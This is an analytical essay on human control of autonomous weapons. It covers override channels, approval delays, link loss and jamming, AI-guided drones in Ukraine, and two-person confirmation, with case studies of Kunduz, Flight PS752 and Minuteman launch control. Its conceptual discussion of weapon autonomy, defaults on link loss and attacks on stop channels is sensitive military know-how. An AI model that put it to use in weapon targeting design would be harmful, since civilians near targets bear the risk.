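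*Reliability Considerations for Launch Vehicle Command Destruct Systems*, a NASA engineering guide, warns that poor design or testing of a rocket's destruct system could set off the charges early and possibly kill the crew or people at the launch site. The range standard therefore requires the receiver to accept an "arm" command before a "terminate" command. Some vehicles also end the flight automatically if they lose the signal, and designers can link two receivers so that neither ends the flight while the other still has contact.

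This model doesn't transfer fully to combat. Test ranges keep people out of the area where debris may fall, and they don't usually face an enemy who is trying to jam them. Duplicate receivers and batteries also add weight and cost, which are hard to justify on a small drone that flies once. But a designer could keep the most important feature, a separate path, by adding one simple receiver that can only block the weapon's release.

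### The Kunduz hospital, 2015

Early on 3 October 2015, an American AC-130U gunship attacked a hospital run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders) in the Afghan city of Kunduz. The crew thought they were firing at a Taliban-held compound about 400 metres away. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016) counted at least 30 dead. MSF later put the toll at 42, including 14 of its staff.

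The aircraft had taken off 69 minutes early, without the usual briefing or a list of protected sites. Headquarters staff emailed the hospital's location, but the aircraft's data link failed on the way and the crew did not receive the message before the attack. Campbell (2015), the general then commanding US forces in Afghanistan, said in *Statement on the Kunduz MSF Hospital Investigation* that the failure also prevented the crew from sending video or electronic messages. Voice radio still worked, but nobody used it to pass on the list.

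A minute before firing, the crew radioed the target's coordinates to their headquarters. The coordinates matched a hospital on the no-strike list, but headquarters staff did not plot them or read them back. An order to hold fire at that point would have prevented the attack.

The first rounds hit at 02:08. At 02:19, MSF's representative phoned an American special operations officer to say that the hospital was under attack. Operations staff asked the crew for the target's coordinates, and then whether their fire was affecting the trauma centre "to the south". The question implied that the hospital and the target were different buildings. The crew answered that all their fire was landing in and around the T-shaped building, which was the hospital. The operations staff did not order a cease-fire.

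The special operations headquarters understood what was happening at 02:25 or 02:33, according to different parts of the U.S. Forces-Afghanistan report, or at 02:37, according to Campbell. Staff contacted the ground commander who had authorised the strike, and his cease-fire order reached the aircraft at 02:38, a minute after its last round had hit the hospital. The crew had permission to fire one more round, still in a malfunctioning gun, at the compound, but after the cease-fire call they fired it into an open field. That is the only round the order clearly kept from hitting the hospital. If the crew fired at a steady rate, about 130 of their 211 rounds came after MSF's first call.

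MSF's own review (2015) differs, estimating that the attack lasted about an hour, possibly 75 minutes. MSF logged calls to the Red Cross, the United Nations and the Pentagon. At 02:56 it texted the NATO-led mission in Afghanistan to insist that the airstrikes stop, and three minutes later it received the reply "I'll do my best, praying for you all". MSF first reported at 03:13 that the attack had stopped.

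The American figure of 30 minutes is probably closer to how long the firing lasted, since investigators had the aircraft's video and audio recordings. But MSF's log shows another failure. Twenty-one minutes after the cease-fire order, the person answering MSF still did not say the attack was over.

By either account, the slowest step was understanding a phone call at headquarters, which took between 6 and 18 minutes. U.S. Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* describes messages passing through several levels of command and calls the steps taken "inadequate". It adds that fighting around the city made it unclear at first who was firing on the hospital. The broken data link made the mistake harder to spot, but staff could still have ordered a cease-fire because they were talking to the crew by radio throughout.

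Staff could have ordered a pause while they compared the coordinates, though this carried military risks. Headquarters believed that troops on the ground needed the gunship's protection, and an enemy could phone in a false report to halt a strike. But the Afghan convoy that the strike was meant to help was about nine kilometres from its objective, and the crew had not seen anyone attack the convoy. When a known hospital reports that it is under fire, pausing for a minute or two to check is the better default.

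### Scoring an override

*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to score overrides for software that chooses its own targets in computer networks. The same scale could apply to a drone. A weapon scores 0 if nobody can abort its attack, 0.5 if aborting depends on a channel that may be unavailable during the operation, and 1 if a designated operator can always abort. Scores in between are possible. The override counts for 30% of a total score for human control. Understanding the weapon and predicting its behavior count for 25% each, and time to intervene and later auditing count for 10% each.

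The scale usefully accounts for whether the channel will be available during the operation. A drone with an excellent stop button would score only 0.5 if the button relied on a satellite link that an enemy could jam.

Adding the scores is harder to defend. A weapon with a permanent abort channel but instantly irreversible actions would score 1 for override and 0 for time, losing only 10% of the total, even though its override would be worthless under the time condition. Multiplying the two scores would correctly give zero. Nayak and colleagues partly deal with this by also requiring a minimum score in each category, but the minimums then largely determine the result and the total adds little.

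The middle score is also very broad, since it could describe a link that works 99% of the time or 10% of the time. The published scores don't always follow the scale. NotPetya, malware that spread from Ukraine to 65 countries in 2017, received 0.29 even though Nayak and colleagues say it had no built-in way to abort, which should give it a score of 0. They describe their weights and scores as illustrative.

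The gunship at Kunduz would score close to 1, because its crew could stop firing at any moment and the controller on the ground could reach them by radio. The score measures whether someone can stop the weapon, but not whether anyone has tested the channel or will decide to use it. A military buyer could reasonably reject a weapon that scored 0, but would also need test records and realistic timings from exercises before accepting one that scored 1.

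### Attacks on the stop channel

One military objection to overrides is that an enemy who learned to forge the stop command could halt a whole fleet of drones during a battle. An enemy could also block genuine stop commands, perhaps without meaning to, by jamming every radio in the area.

Authentication protects against forged commands. The operator's equipment uses a secret key to compute a code from the message, and the weapon accepts the command only if the code is valid. A counter in each message prevents an enemy from reusing a recorded stop command. If every drone has its own key, capturing one doesn't expose the others. But authentication can't get a message through jamming, and if a technician loads the wrong key, the weapon will reject a genuine stop command. Nobody may notice that fault, so tests need to use real authenticated commands.

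Local stops work without a radio link. A weapon can carry a map boundary, a time limit or a list of protected sites, and abandon an attack that would violate them. Some flight termination systems already use a similar method, in which an onboard computer ends the flight if the vehicle breaks preset limits. An enemy might fool such a computer with false navigation signals. The Range Commanders Council requires at least two independent tracking sources for it. A local stop also depends on the data loaded into it. A local stop on the gunship could have protected the Kunduz hospital only if the no-strike list had reached the aircraft.

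How easy it should be to stop a weapon depends on how much harm a false stop command would do. If an enemy sends one to a drone attacking a commander's truck, the commander escapes, but the force may find him again, so the drone can reasonably accept a stop command from any of several people, over several channels. If a false command keeps a ship's gun from firing at an incoming missile, the crew may die, so it is reasonable for the gun to accept a stop command only from a guarded switch on board.

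## When an approval is late or the link is lost

A weapon that needs a person's approval to fire has to do something while it waits, and its designers usually decide what that will be long before anyone knows who the target is. Suppose a drone has requested approval to fire on four people beside a truck and has received no reply for a minute. The drone can't directly tell whether the officer is busy and may still answer, or the radio is dead and an answer may never come.

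### Four failures and their defaults

A request for approval may never reach the approver. The approver may answer slowly, or the answer may arrive after the scene has changed. The link may also fail completely, blocking all requests, answers and stop commands. The weapon's default is what it does in each of these cases unless someone intervenes.

| Failure | If the weapon holds fire | If the weapon goes ahead |
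|---|---|---|
| The request never arrives | It waits and asks again. Troops who need the strike bear the risk, because nobody is considering it. | It fires without an answer. People near the target bear the risk, because no approver has looked at them. |
| The answer is slow | It loiters, or returns when fuel runs low. Troops bear the risk, and the target may escape. | It fires at a deadline. People near the target bear a risk that grows as the approver gets busier. |
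| The answer is out of date | It discards the approval and asks again. The target may escape in the meantime. | It continues on the old approval. Anyone who has arrived since then bears the risk. |
| The link is gone | It returns, or loiters until the link recovers. The force may lose both the drone and the target. | It continues the attack, or picks a target itself. People near the target bear the risk, and no stop command can help them. |

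A clearance server can remove much of the crew's doubt about a pending request by sending one short acknowledgement when the request arrives and another when an officer opens it. A crew that gets no acknowledgement within a few seconds should resend the request or try another channel. An out-of-date approval is harder to notice than a missing reply, because the crew has received the approval it requested.

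Weapons also differ in how long they can wait. A launcher on the ground can wait for hours. A large drone can loiter until its fuel runs low, but a small battery-powered one may have only minutes before it must return or crash. If it returns, an enemy may follow it back to its crew.

### A queue in front of one approver

Slow answers can come from busy people as well as slow equipment. The following example is illustrative and does not describe any real headquarters. One officer handles 60 requests an hour on average, and requests arrive at random. Then:

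mean time to an answer = 1 ÷ (service rate − arrival rate)

At 30 requests an hour, the mean wait is 1/30 of an hour, or 2 minutes. At 54 an hour, it is 1/6 of an hour, or 10 minutes. This 80% increase in workload makes the mean wait five times as long.

Now suppose the weapon fires if it gets no answer in 5 minutes. In this model, the share of requests still unanswered after a given time is:

share unanswered = e^(−(service rate − arrival rate) × time)

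With rates per minute, the lower load gives e^(−0.5 × 5), or about 8%, which means two or three shots an hour without a human answer. The higher load gives e^(−0.1 × 5), or about 61%, which means 33 an hour. If the army tested this rule in a quiet exercise, it would look like human control with a few exceptions, but on a busy night the weapon would fire on most requests without a human answer.

The model assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, that handling times follow an exponential distribution (many short, a few long), and that the officer works through every request in order, including those on which a weapon has already fired. Keeping those expired requests in the queue matters a great deal. If the server deletes each request at the 5-minute mark, the officer has less to do, and the unanswered shares fall to about 4% and 13%. The higher load would still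 produce seven unanswered shots an hour. Real combat may be worse than the model, because an enemy attack produces requests in bunches. Above 60 requests an hour, an officer who must answer them all falls further behind for as long as the attack lasts.

With a second officer, each would handle 27 requests an hour, the mean wait would drop below 2 minutes, and the unanswered share would fall to about 6%. If the original officer worked alone but spent 45 seconds on each request instead of 60, the unanswered share at the higher load would fall to about 11%, but every target would get less scrutiny.

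ARI, an American AI policy group, has proposed that Congress guarantee at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon engages, with the aim of making human approval the norm. Five seconds is a low minimum, though, since an officer who spent only that long on each request could get through 720 an hour. A guaranteed window also does not require an answer, so a weapon could wait five seconds, receive no reply and fire.

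If the weapon instead holds fire when the deadline passes, the officer responds no faster, but no unanswered request leads to a shot. Some targets will escape, and commanders can see from the number of expired requests that they need more approvers.

### Approvals that go out of date

An officer approves an attack on a target in particular surroundings, and either can change during a delay. A car travelling at 15 metres a second, an ordinary town speed, covers 1,350 metres in 90 seconds. A missile that flies to the coordinates in a 90-second-old request will hit an empty road or whoever is there now. A missile that follows the car will reach the right vehicle, but the car may have turned into a crowded street or picked up passengers.

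One safeguard is an expiry time, after which the weapon treats the approval as a refusal. The clock should start when the camera recorded the scene, not when the officer approved the strike. In the drone example, suppose the missile endangers anyone within 60 metres of the truck, and the operator has checked that nobody else is within 120 metres. Someone walking towards the truck at 1.5 metres a second could enter the danger area after 40 seconds. If the missile takes 25 seconds to arrive, the drone must release it within 15 seconds of that check. The drone's clock must also match the server's, because a drone whose clock is a minute slow would accept an approval for a minute too long.

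Short expiry times work badly with long queues. At 54 requests an hour, only about 6% of answers would arrive within 40 seconds of the request, and every expired approval would add another request to the queue. A live picture avoids most of this problem because the officer judges the scene as it looks when answering.

NATO requires another safeguard, positive identification just before an attack. Software on the drone may be able to do part of this by checking that the truck is still the same one, and perhaps that four people are still beside it. If it counts five, it can hold fire. It shouldn't treat the fifth person as making no difference, because that judgment belongs to the person who approves the attack. Without a link, the drone can't get a new decision from a person, so the cautious design is to break off the attack.

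The weapon must also detect whether it still has a link. Engineers typically use regular "still connected" signals, often called heartbeats, and treat the link as lost after several misses. Suppose the operator's station sends one signal a second and 10% are lost at random. Declaring the link lost after three misses in a row would cause about three false alarms an hour. Waiting for five would cut this to about one every 31 hours, but the weapon would take longer to detect a real loss. In practice, misses come in clusters when a hill or a jammer blocks the signal, so engineers would have to measure the true rates in the field.

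A heartbeat signal shows that the radio works, but not that anyone is watching the screen. Train makers address a similar problem by requiring drivers to press a pedal or button from time to time. An operator's console could require a similar response, but this would add another distraction.

Armed forces rarely publish such settings for real clearance systems, so outsiders generally don't know how long an approval lasts, how many missed signals count as a lost link, or how many requests one approver handles in battle. They therefore can't say whether the waits in the queue example are too long or too short.

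### Flight PS752

On 8 January 2020, an air-defence crew of Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752 shortly after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. About four hours earlier, Iran had fired ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that housed American troops. Its air defences were on the highest alert for a counterattack, but the airport stayed open.

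The Civil Aviation Organization of the Islamic Republic of Iran's *PS752 Accident Investigation* (2020) traces the shooting to a chain of errors. After moving their launcher, the crew failed to realign it with north, so it showed every aircraft 107 degrees away from its true direction. The airliner was approaching from the south-east, where the airport is, but on the operator's display it appeared to come from roughly the south-west. The operator reported it to a coordination centre 25 seconds after detecting it, but the network did not deliver the message. He fired 20 seconds after sending it, having received no answer, and launched a second missile 30 seconds after the first.

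By this account, the request never arrived and the operator should have waited. Iranian procedure did not allow him to fire without an order if he could not reach the centre. But the launcher evidently needed no code or signal from the centre, so the rule depended entirely on the operator obeying it. A technical lock could have saved the airliner, but it could also have left the launcher's crew defenceless if the network had failed during a real attack.

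The centre may have had the information the operator needed. Janes, a defence publisher, pointed out that the centre had cleared the flight to depart, so it might have noticed the alignment error if it had received the report.

The Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) is highly critical of Iran's explanation. Canada's team found nothing to contradict Iran's central claim that the operator mistook the airliner for a threat and fired without approval, but it could not confirm that he had ever tried to contact the centre. The team also objected that Iran had blamed the operator while leaving its military's wider decisions out of the investigation.

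Much of the dispute concerns the hours before the shooting. Nine other flights had left the airport that morning. If the launcher was operating and misaligned, those aircraft should also have appeared in the wrong place, and the operator's superiors should have noticed the error when he asked about them. Iran said the launcher became misaligned when it was moved 100 metres at 04:54, and was then on standby until 06:07, five minutes before PS752 took off. Four airliners left during that standby period. Canada's team found it hard to believe that a unit on the highest alert had been inactive for over an hour.

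The team also asked why the communications failure had apparently affected only one launcher. It found no evidence of jamming and thought it more likely that the network lacked capacity or that the staff had more messages than they could process. A high alert causes both problems at once, as in the queue example, because crews send more requests when the people answering them are busiest. Iran did not say whether the crew had a backup line.

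Canada had a stake in the case, since 55 of its citizens had died. Its team used classified intelligence but had no access to the launcher's recorders or crew, so it based part of its argument on how armed forces normally operate. Its criticism of the planning is strong even without the disputed details, because Iran put a launcher on high alert near an open airport and has not shown that the operator had any other way to reach his superiors when the network failed.

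Iran's *Appeal Relating to the Jurisdiction of the ICAO Council under Article 84* (2025), filed at the International Court of Justice, repeats that the military fired two missiles without authorisation and against its own regulations. Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom filed their reply in March 2026, according to the families' association PS752 Justice. The appeal concerns whether the UN's civil aviation agency can hear the four countries' complaint, so it may not settle what happened between the operator and the centre.

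### Satellite delay and jamming

Even a working link adds delay. Many satellites that relay drone communications orbit about 36,000 kilometres above the equator. A radio signal takes about a quarter of a second to travel up and back down, so a request and its answer spend about half a second in transit. Compressing, encrypting and routing video adds to the delay. Half a second hardly matters to an officer who needs a minute to decide, but it makes steering harder because a car travelling at 15 metres a second moves 7.5 metres in that time.

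Jamming can cut the link entirely. A jammer transmits noise on the frequency the drone uses to receive commands, until the drone can no longer pick out its operator's signal. In open air, the strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance, so a drone 20 kilometres from its operator and 1 kilometre from an equally powerful jammer receives the jammer's signal 400 times more strongly. Directional antennas and rapid changes of frequency help, but the link still tends to fail close to the target, where an operator is most likely to see a reason to stop the attack.

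### Drones that attack without a link

In Ukraine, both sides responded to jamming by letting drones finish an attack alone. *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025) describes a pilot who hit what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometres away and thought the strike would have been impossible without guidance software. The software locks onto the target in the drone's camera image and can keep the drone flying towards it after the pilot loses contact. Ukraine has put some of these systems into thousands of drones, and says a human must make any decision to strike.

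When a pilot picks the target before the link fails, the weapon is still semi-autonomous, but time passes between the approval and the strike. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour needs 90 seconds to cover the last 2.5 kilometres. The software can follow a moving car during that time, but this doesn't help if a child gets into the car after the pilot has approved the strike. The software may also influence the choice of target. The pilot told Pavlov and Hunder that it had learned to recognise cars and motorcycles and would adjust his aim towards one. If two cars were close together, that adjustment could decide which one the drone hit.

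The newsletter Trench Art dates the large-scale use of AI targeting on short-range drones to 2025, and on longer-range fixed-wing drones to 2026. In September, Rozouvan (2026) reported in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets within three months. The Hornet can fly more than 200 kilometres, and its software can detect, track and engage targets by itself. An unnamed defence source said most of the strikes used AI guidance and targeting. That description could cover both targets that a pilot had selected and targets that the software had found.

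The military benefit appears real. *Intermediate-Range Strike Drones* (2026), a commentary from the Singapore research school RSIS, reports that analysts counted 130 strikes by such drones on Russian supply vehicles in May 2026 and that Russian jamming had not kept pace with the new guidance. Rozouvan quotes a Russian security source, via the state news agency Tass, as saying that most of the Ukrainian drones flew pre-programmed routes but that people still controlled some of those sent against high-value targets.

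*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the think tank CSIS, found that these weapons typically don't find, select and engage targets entirely by themselves. Russia's V2U drone may be an exception. It can fly for up to an hour at 60 kilometres an hour and strike without human intervention, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia's new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine's best weapons*. If the last human decision was to launch it, that decision could be an hour old when the drone attacks.

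On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone heading for a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia hit a wall and killed three civilians. *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (The Insider, 2026) reports that these were the first civilian deaths Ukraine had documented from a Russian drone with autonomous AI targeting. *The AI drone that killed on its own* (Staples, 2026) reports that the software had targeted propane tanks but the drone missed them. Investigators found a small Nvidia computer in the wreckage and no antenna. Nvidia does not sell the computer in Russia, but *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) notes that it is available on resale markets.

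Ukrainian investigators also examined wreckage from other attacks and, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target. The Insider, Tu.no and Staples all rely on the same New York Times report, and much of its evidence comes from one side in the war. The missing antenna is good evidence that nobody could redirect or recall the drone, but weaker evidence about how the drone chose its target, because a drone without a link could also fly to coordinates entered before launch.

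If the investigators are right, the builders of this drone left out the link from the start, so its autonomy was not a fallback for lost contact, and no one could send it a late approval or an override. Jamming doesn't force every designer to leave out the link. Some short-range drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot affect, and their pilots can keep control until impact. The cable limits their range and may snag or break.

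### Does holding fire reward the jammer?

The main military objection to a cautious default is that the enemy could exploit it to stop an attack. If every drone turns back when it loses contact, a cheap jammer on each lorry will protect a convoy, and the troops who needed the strike will suffer. ARI accepts that lost communications are the strongest operational case for autonomy, but adds that errors are also most dangerous then, because nobody can recall the weapon.

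Ukraine's experience supports the objection. Jamming brought down many drones on both sides before they reached their targets, and drones that can complete an attack without a link now get through. An army that gave up this ability while its enemy kept it would complete fewer strikes and probably lose more soldiers. But this doesn't mean a drone without a link should be free to choose any target.

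Commanders can set limits in advance on the place, time and type of target, such as armoured vehicles only. Within those limits, the weapon can still attack if the enemy jams the link. This works best on a road that only military vehicles use. It works poorly in a city, because a limit on the type of target doesn't control who else is nearby, such as the three people in Zaporizhzhia, who were not the drone's target.

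An army can also give authority to a local commander who is close enough to use a short-range radio or a cable. The link is then harder to jam, and fewer requests go to a busy headquarters. But local commanders need the right information as well as the authority. The crew near Tehran was beside the launcher but misunderstood the situation, while the distant centre had probably received the airliner's flight details. Canada's team thought it likely that Iran had delegated authority to fire to a lower level than usual that night, though not to the operator himself.

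The case for an exception is strongest for defence against incoming weapons, since a ship's crew may have only seconds to stop a missile. ARI would exempt time-critical defensive systems from its five-second rule and let commanders waive the rule in other cases. But the operator who shot down PS752 thought he was facing a cruise missile, so an exception that depended on his belief would have permitted the shot.

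A safer exception would rely on measurements that the same mistake could not distort. Missile experts told Canada's team that the alignment error changed the direction from which the airliner seemed to come, but should not have affected its apparent speed or climb. It is uncertain whether those measurements would have been enough. The Government of Canada states in one place that a launcher in good condition should let an operator tell a cruise missile from a large airliner, and in another that the launcher cannot easily do so by itself. A launcher near an open airport should therefore also have a live feed of civilian flights before its crew may fire without approval.

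For attacks on ground targets, a reasonable compromise is to let a drone that has lost its link finish its attack only if a person has already selected the target, the approval has not expired, and no new people are in view. Otherwise it should break off and try to regain contact. Jammers would still save some convoys, which is a real military disadvantage. But a rule that lets the drone fire because nobody answered is much harder to justify, since a missing reply is no evidence of who is near the target.

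## How two-person control works, and its arithmetic

Even a timely approval can be wrong or come from someone without the authority to give it. Dual confirmation guards against both problems by requiring two separate people or sources to confirm before anyone uses lethal force. Its best-known form is the two-person rule for nuclear weapons, which bars anyone from handling or launching one alone.

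### Launching a Minuteman missile

Minuteman III missiles stand in underground silos in the United States. Pairs of Air Force officers control them from separate bunkers called launch control centres. A launch takes four steps:

1. A coded order arrives. Both officers compare its code with one in a sealed packet, which they keep in a safe with two locks. Each officer can open only one of the locks.
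2. If the codes match, the officers enter another code that enables the missiles. Wiese, in *The myth of the big red button*, quotes an Air Force code controller who compares this to cocking a pistol.
3. The officers turn their keys at the same moment, which sends the missiles one "vote" to launch.
4. A crew in another centre, or on an airborne command post, sends a second vote.

The National Park Service's *EWO Countdown* describes a control centre where the two keys were 12 feet (3.7 metres) apart, too far for one officer to turn both. Wiese describes a different safeguard, in which the crew must turn a key and three other switches at the same time, so one person's two hands are not enough.

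Other crews can also stop a launch. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023) normally require at least two centres to monitor each missile and be able to block a launch command. A crew that sees an unauthorised command must start blocking it immediately. After a single launch vote, a timer must run for at least 30 minutes to give the other centres time to react. The rules don't state what happens when the timer runs out. Presumably the single vote can then take effect, since a minimum delay would otherwise have little purpose. This may be meant to let the last surviving centre launch after an attack.

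If one centre could launch a missile and no other could stop it, crews must lock the missile's safety switch by hand. When only one centre in a squadron is still working, its launch panel normally holds only the inhibit code, so its crew can prevent a launch but not start one. At high alert, the Air Force lets the crew keep its launch codes until a second crew can join it.

### Permissive action links

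A permissive action link is a coded lock in or on a nuclear weapon. Nobody can arm or launch the weapon without the code, which its guards don't normally have. The United States developed these locks partly because it kept nuclear weapons in allied countries, where someone might seize them. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered the locks for all US nuclear weapons in Europe. Some early versions had a five-number combination that two people shared. Each knew two numbers that the other didn't, and both knew the middle one. Later versions shut down after several wrong attempts.

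The two-person rule divides power among the people beside the weapon, so two conspirators can defeat it. A permissive action link divides power between those people and whoever holds the code. Similarly, crews of US missile submarines keep some launch keys in a safe that nobody on board can open until the combination arrives with a launch order. The launcher that shot down Flight PS752 apparently had no lock of this kind.

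American commanders resisted the locks at first because a fault or a missing code could leave their weapons useless in a crisis. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear safety, said this worry led the Air Force to set the Minuteman code to eight zeros, and that crews confirmed the setting as part of their launch checklist until 1977. The Air Force told Congress that it had never used such a code to enable a Minuteman.

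### A genuine order can be a mistake

According to the U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013), the two-person rule ensures that "a lone individual cannot perform an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure". It therefore protects against a rogue officer, a thief or a slip of the hand, but not against a mistaken order properly given by someone with authority. If a president believed a false warning of attack and ordered a launch, the order would be genuine and its codes would match.

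The president can order a nuclear launch without a second person's consent. The Air Force discharged Major Harold Hering after he asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president.

The launch crew's job is to confirm who sent the order, and the Air Force does not want them to reconsider it. Wiese explains that the Air Force's screening programme tries to remove people who might launch without orders and people who might refuse to turn their keys when ordered. It screens out those who might refuse because two officers in a bunker know much less than the president about what is happening, and because an enemy might be more willing to attack if it expected crews to disobey.

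The nuclear two-person rule is only a limited guide to drone strikes. If two soldiers check that an approval to kill four people at a truck carries the correct code from the general, they rule out a forgery, but neither has checked whether one of the four is the enemy commander. To catch a mistaken identification, the second person has to examine the evidence.

### Four kinds of second confirmation

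The simplest safeguard to add is a second operator, who may notice a misread coordinate or a child the first operator missed. But if both watch the same video with the same wrong label on it, they may make the same mistake.

An independent sensor can provide evidence missing from the operator's video. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, gives the example of US Navy navigators, who compare a satellite position with bearings to landmarks. Agreement is strong evidence that the position is right, because few faults would affect both in the same way. The drone's second source might be a radio receiver that picks up the commander's known transmitter. But even different sensors are never completely independent. Downer notes that violent shaking could disrupt an aircraft's pressure and temperature gauges together. Smoke over the truck could similarly degrade the images from two kinds of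 camera.

Confirmation could also come from a source that uses no AI, as a bill in the US House of Representatives would require. A soldier with binoculars would not share an image-recognition program's tendency to mistake one kind of truck for another. But if the soldier relied on the program's output to know where to look and whom to expect, it could still influence what the soldier reports. Sources without AI also make mistakes, like the petty officer's false altitude reports on the USS Vincennes.

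Requiring approval at two levels of command can add information that sensors can't provide. Officers at a regional headquarters may know that the three strangers are friendly agents, or that negotiations with the commander begin tomorrow. But a second approval takes more time, and it adds little if the senior officer has no separate evidence, as in the Vincennes case.

### Blind and sequential checking

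In blind checking, the second person decides without knowing the first person's answer. In sequential checking, the second person sees that answer and may defer to it. Suppose each checker, working alone, would approve 10% of bad requests. Two independent blind checkers would together approve 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of them. If seeing a colleague's "yes" raises the second checker's error rate to 50%, the pair will approve 0.1 × 0.5, or 5%. The 50% is illustrative, and the real figure has to come from experiments on double-checking.

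Blind checking prevents one person's mistake from influencing the other, but it doesn't help when both people see the same false label. Only giving them separate evidence addresses that problem. Yellman (2006) makes a similar distinction for engineering failures, separating cases where one failure causes another from cases where an outside event causes both.

Sequential checking lets the second checker ask what the first one saw and concentrate on the weakest evidence. It also saves some work, since nobody rechecks a refused request, but it takes longer. If each check takes a minute, two blind checkers can finish in one minute by working at the same time, while sequential checkers need two.

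Either method needs more staff. In the earlier queue example, a second officer shortened the wait by taking half the requests. If both officers must examine every request, the average wait is again at least 10 minutes.

### What a second checker gains and costs

If two checkers make independent mistakes, the chance that both approve a bad request is the product of their error rates:

0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 1%

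Common-cause errors weaken this protection. Suppose 30% of each checker's wrong approvals come from something that misleads both, such as a false label on a shared display. Then:

0.3 × 0.1 + (0.7 × 0.1)² ≈ 0.035, or 3.5%

The first term, shared mistakes, accounts for 3 of the 3.5 percentage points. Adding a third checker who sees the same display and must also agree would only lower the total to about 3.0%. Giving the second checker different evidence would be better. If that reduced the shared part from 30% to 10%, two checkers would approve about 1.8% of bad requests.

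The first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5, in 1996, shows that a backup may not fail independently of the computer it backs up. According to Downer, software produced a number too large for the guidance computer to handle, so the computer shut down and handed control to its backup. The backup was identical and shut down for the same reason within milliseconds.

A second checker also prevents some valid strikes. If each wrongly refuses 5% of valid requests, and both must approve, the pair refuses:

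1 − 0.95² = 0.0975, or 9.75%

Voting can reduce this problem. With three checkers, a force could fire if any two approved. The chance of a wrong approval is the chance that exactly two checkers are wrong plus the chance that all three are:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8%

The same calculation with 5% gives a wrong-refusal rate of 0.7%. The table compares the rules, first when errors are independent and then when 30% of each kind of error has a common cause.

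| Rule | Bad requests approved | Valid requests refused | Bad requests approved, 30% common cause | Valid requests refused, 30% common cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One checker | 10% | 5% | 10% | 5% |
| Both of two | 1% | 9.75% | 3.5% | 8.4% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 0.7% | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| All of three | 0.1% | 14.3% | 3.0% | 11.6% |

If checkers make errors independently, two-of-three voting approves fewer bad requests and rejects fewer good ones than a single checker, but it takes three people's time. It still approves more bad requests than a two-person check in which both must approve.

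Downer traces majority voting in engineering to the mathematician John von Neumann, who in 1956 was trying to build reliable computers from unreliable parts. Several identical machines receive the same data, and the system accepts the answer that most of them give. This corrects for a faulty machine but not for false data. Likewise, a vote among three officers can correct for one officer's mistake but not for an error in the video feed they share. The component that counts the votes must also work, because careful checking is wasted if a clearance server records a refusal as an approval.

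The value of a second checker depends heavily on how many requests are bad. Suppose 100 of 1,000 requests are bad. One checker would approve 10 of them and refuse 45 valid requests. Two independent checkers would approve 1 bad request and refuse about 88 valid ones. The second checker therefore prevents nine wrongful strikes and blocks 43 more valid requests, or about five for each wrongful strike prevented. If only 10 of the 1,000 requests were bad, the second checker would, at the same error rates, block about 52 more valid requests for each wrongful strike prevented.

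This is a serious military argument against requiring dual confirmation everywhere, especially for missile defence in mid-ocean, where bad requests may be rare. The argument is weaker for the strike on the truck, because the operator can collect more evidence and ask again.

### Two to fire, one to stop

If two people must agree to fire, either can prevent the shot by refusing. An asymmetric rule also lets either of them cancel the attack after both have approved it. Suppose both are watching a targeted truck, and each has an independent 60% chance of noticing a child in time. If either can stop the attack, the chance of stopping it is 1 − 0.4², or 84%. If both must agree to stop it, the chance is 0.6², or 36%.

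Under a one-to-stop rule, the Vincennes officer who warned that the aircraft might be commercial could have blocked the launch until someone checked. But any frightened or mistaken crew member could also have blocked a launch during a real attack.

The Minuteman system only partly follows the asymmetric rule. A single centre can inhibit a launch, but Wiese reports that several centres together can override one that tries to block an authorised launch. Without this override, one saboteur could disable part of the nuclear force.

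### Sagan's case against extra safeguards

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra safeguards can make a system less safe. He was writing about adding guards at nuclear sites after the September 2001 attacks, but his three main reasons also apply to people who check strikes.

One reason is common-cause error, where an extra component may introduce a fault that disables everything else. Downer illustrates this with an imaginary aircraft that can fly on one engine. Each engine has a 10% chance of failing during a flight, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. The chance of disaster is about 2.8% with two engines and about 3.9% with four, because the added risk of an explosion outweighs the reduced risk of losing every engine.

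People can introduce similar faults. Each additional person with access to launch codes is someone an enemy could bribe or threaten. Bunn and Sagan's *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* describes a bank in Northern Ireland whose vault needed two managers to open it. In 2004 thieves kidnapped both managers' families, forced the managers to help and took £26 million.

Sagan also warned that people may check less carefully when they know that someone else is checking. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspects that this happened with NASA's Genesis spacecraft. More than 100 people had reviewed it, but it crashed, apparently because switches had been installed upside down.

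A second check stops helping if both checkers are careless enough. In the earlier arithmetic, a careful checker wrongly approves 10% of bad requests. Two independent checkers would do no better than that if each wrongly approved about 32%, since 0.32² is about 0.1. If 30% of their errors had a common cause, an error rate of about 24% each would be enough to cancel the benefit.

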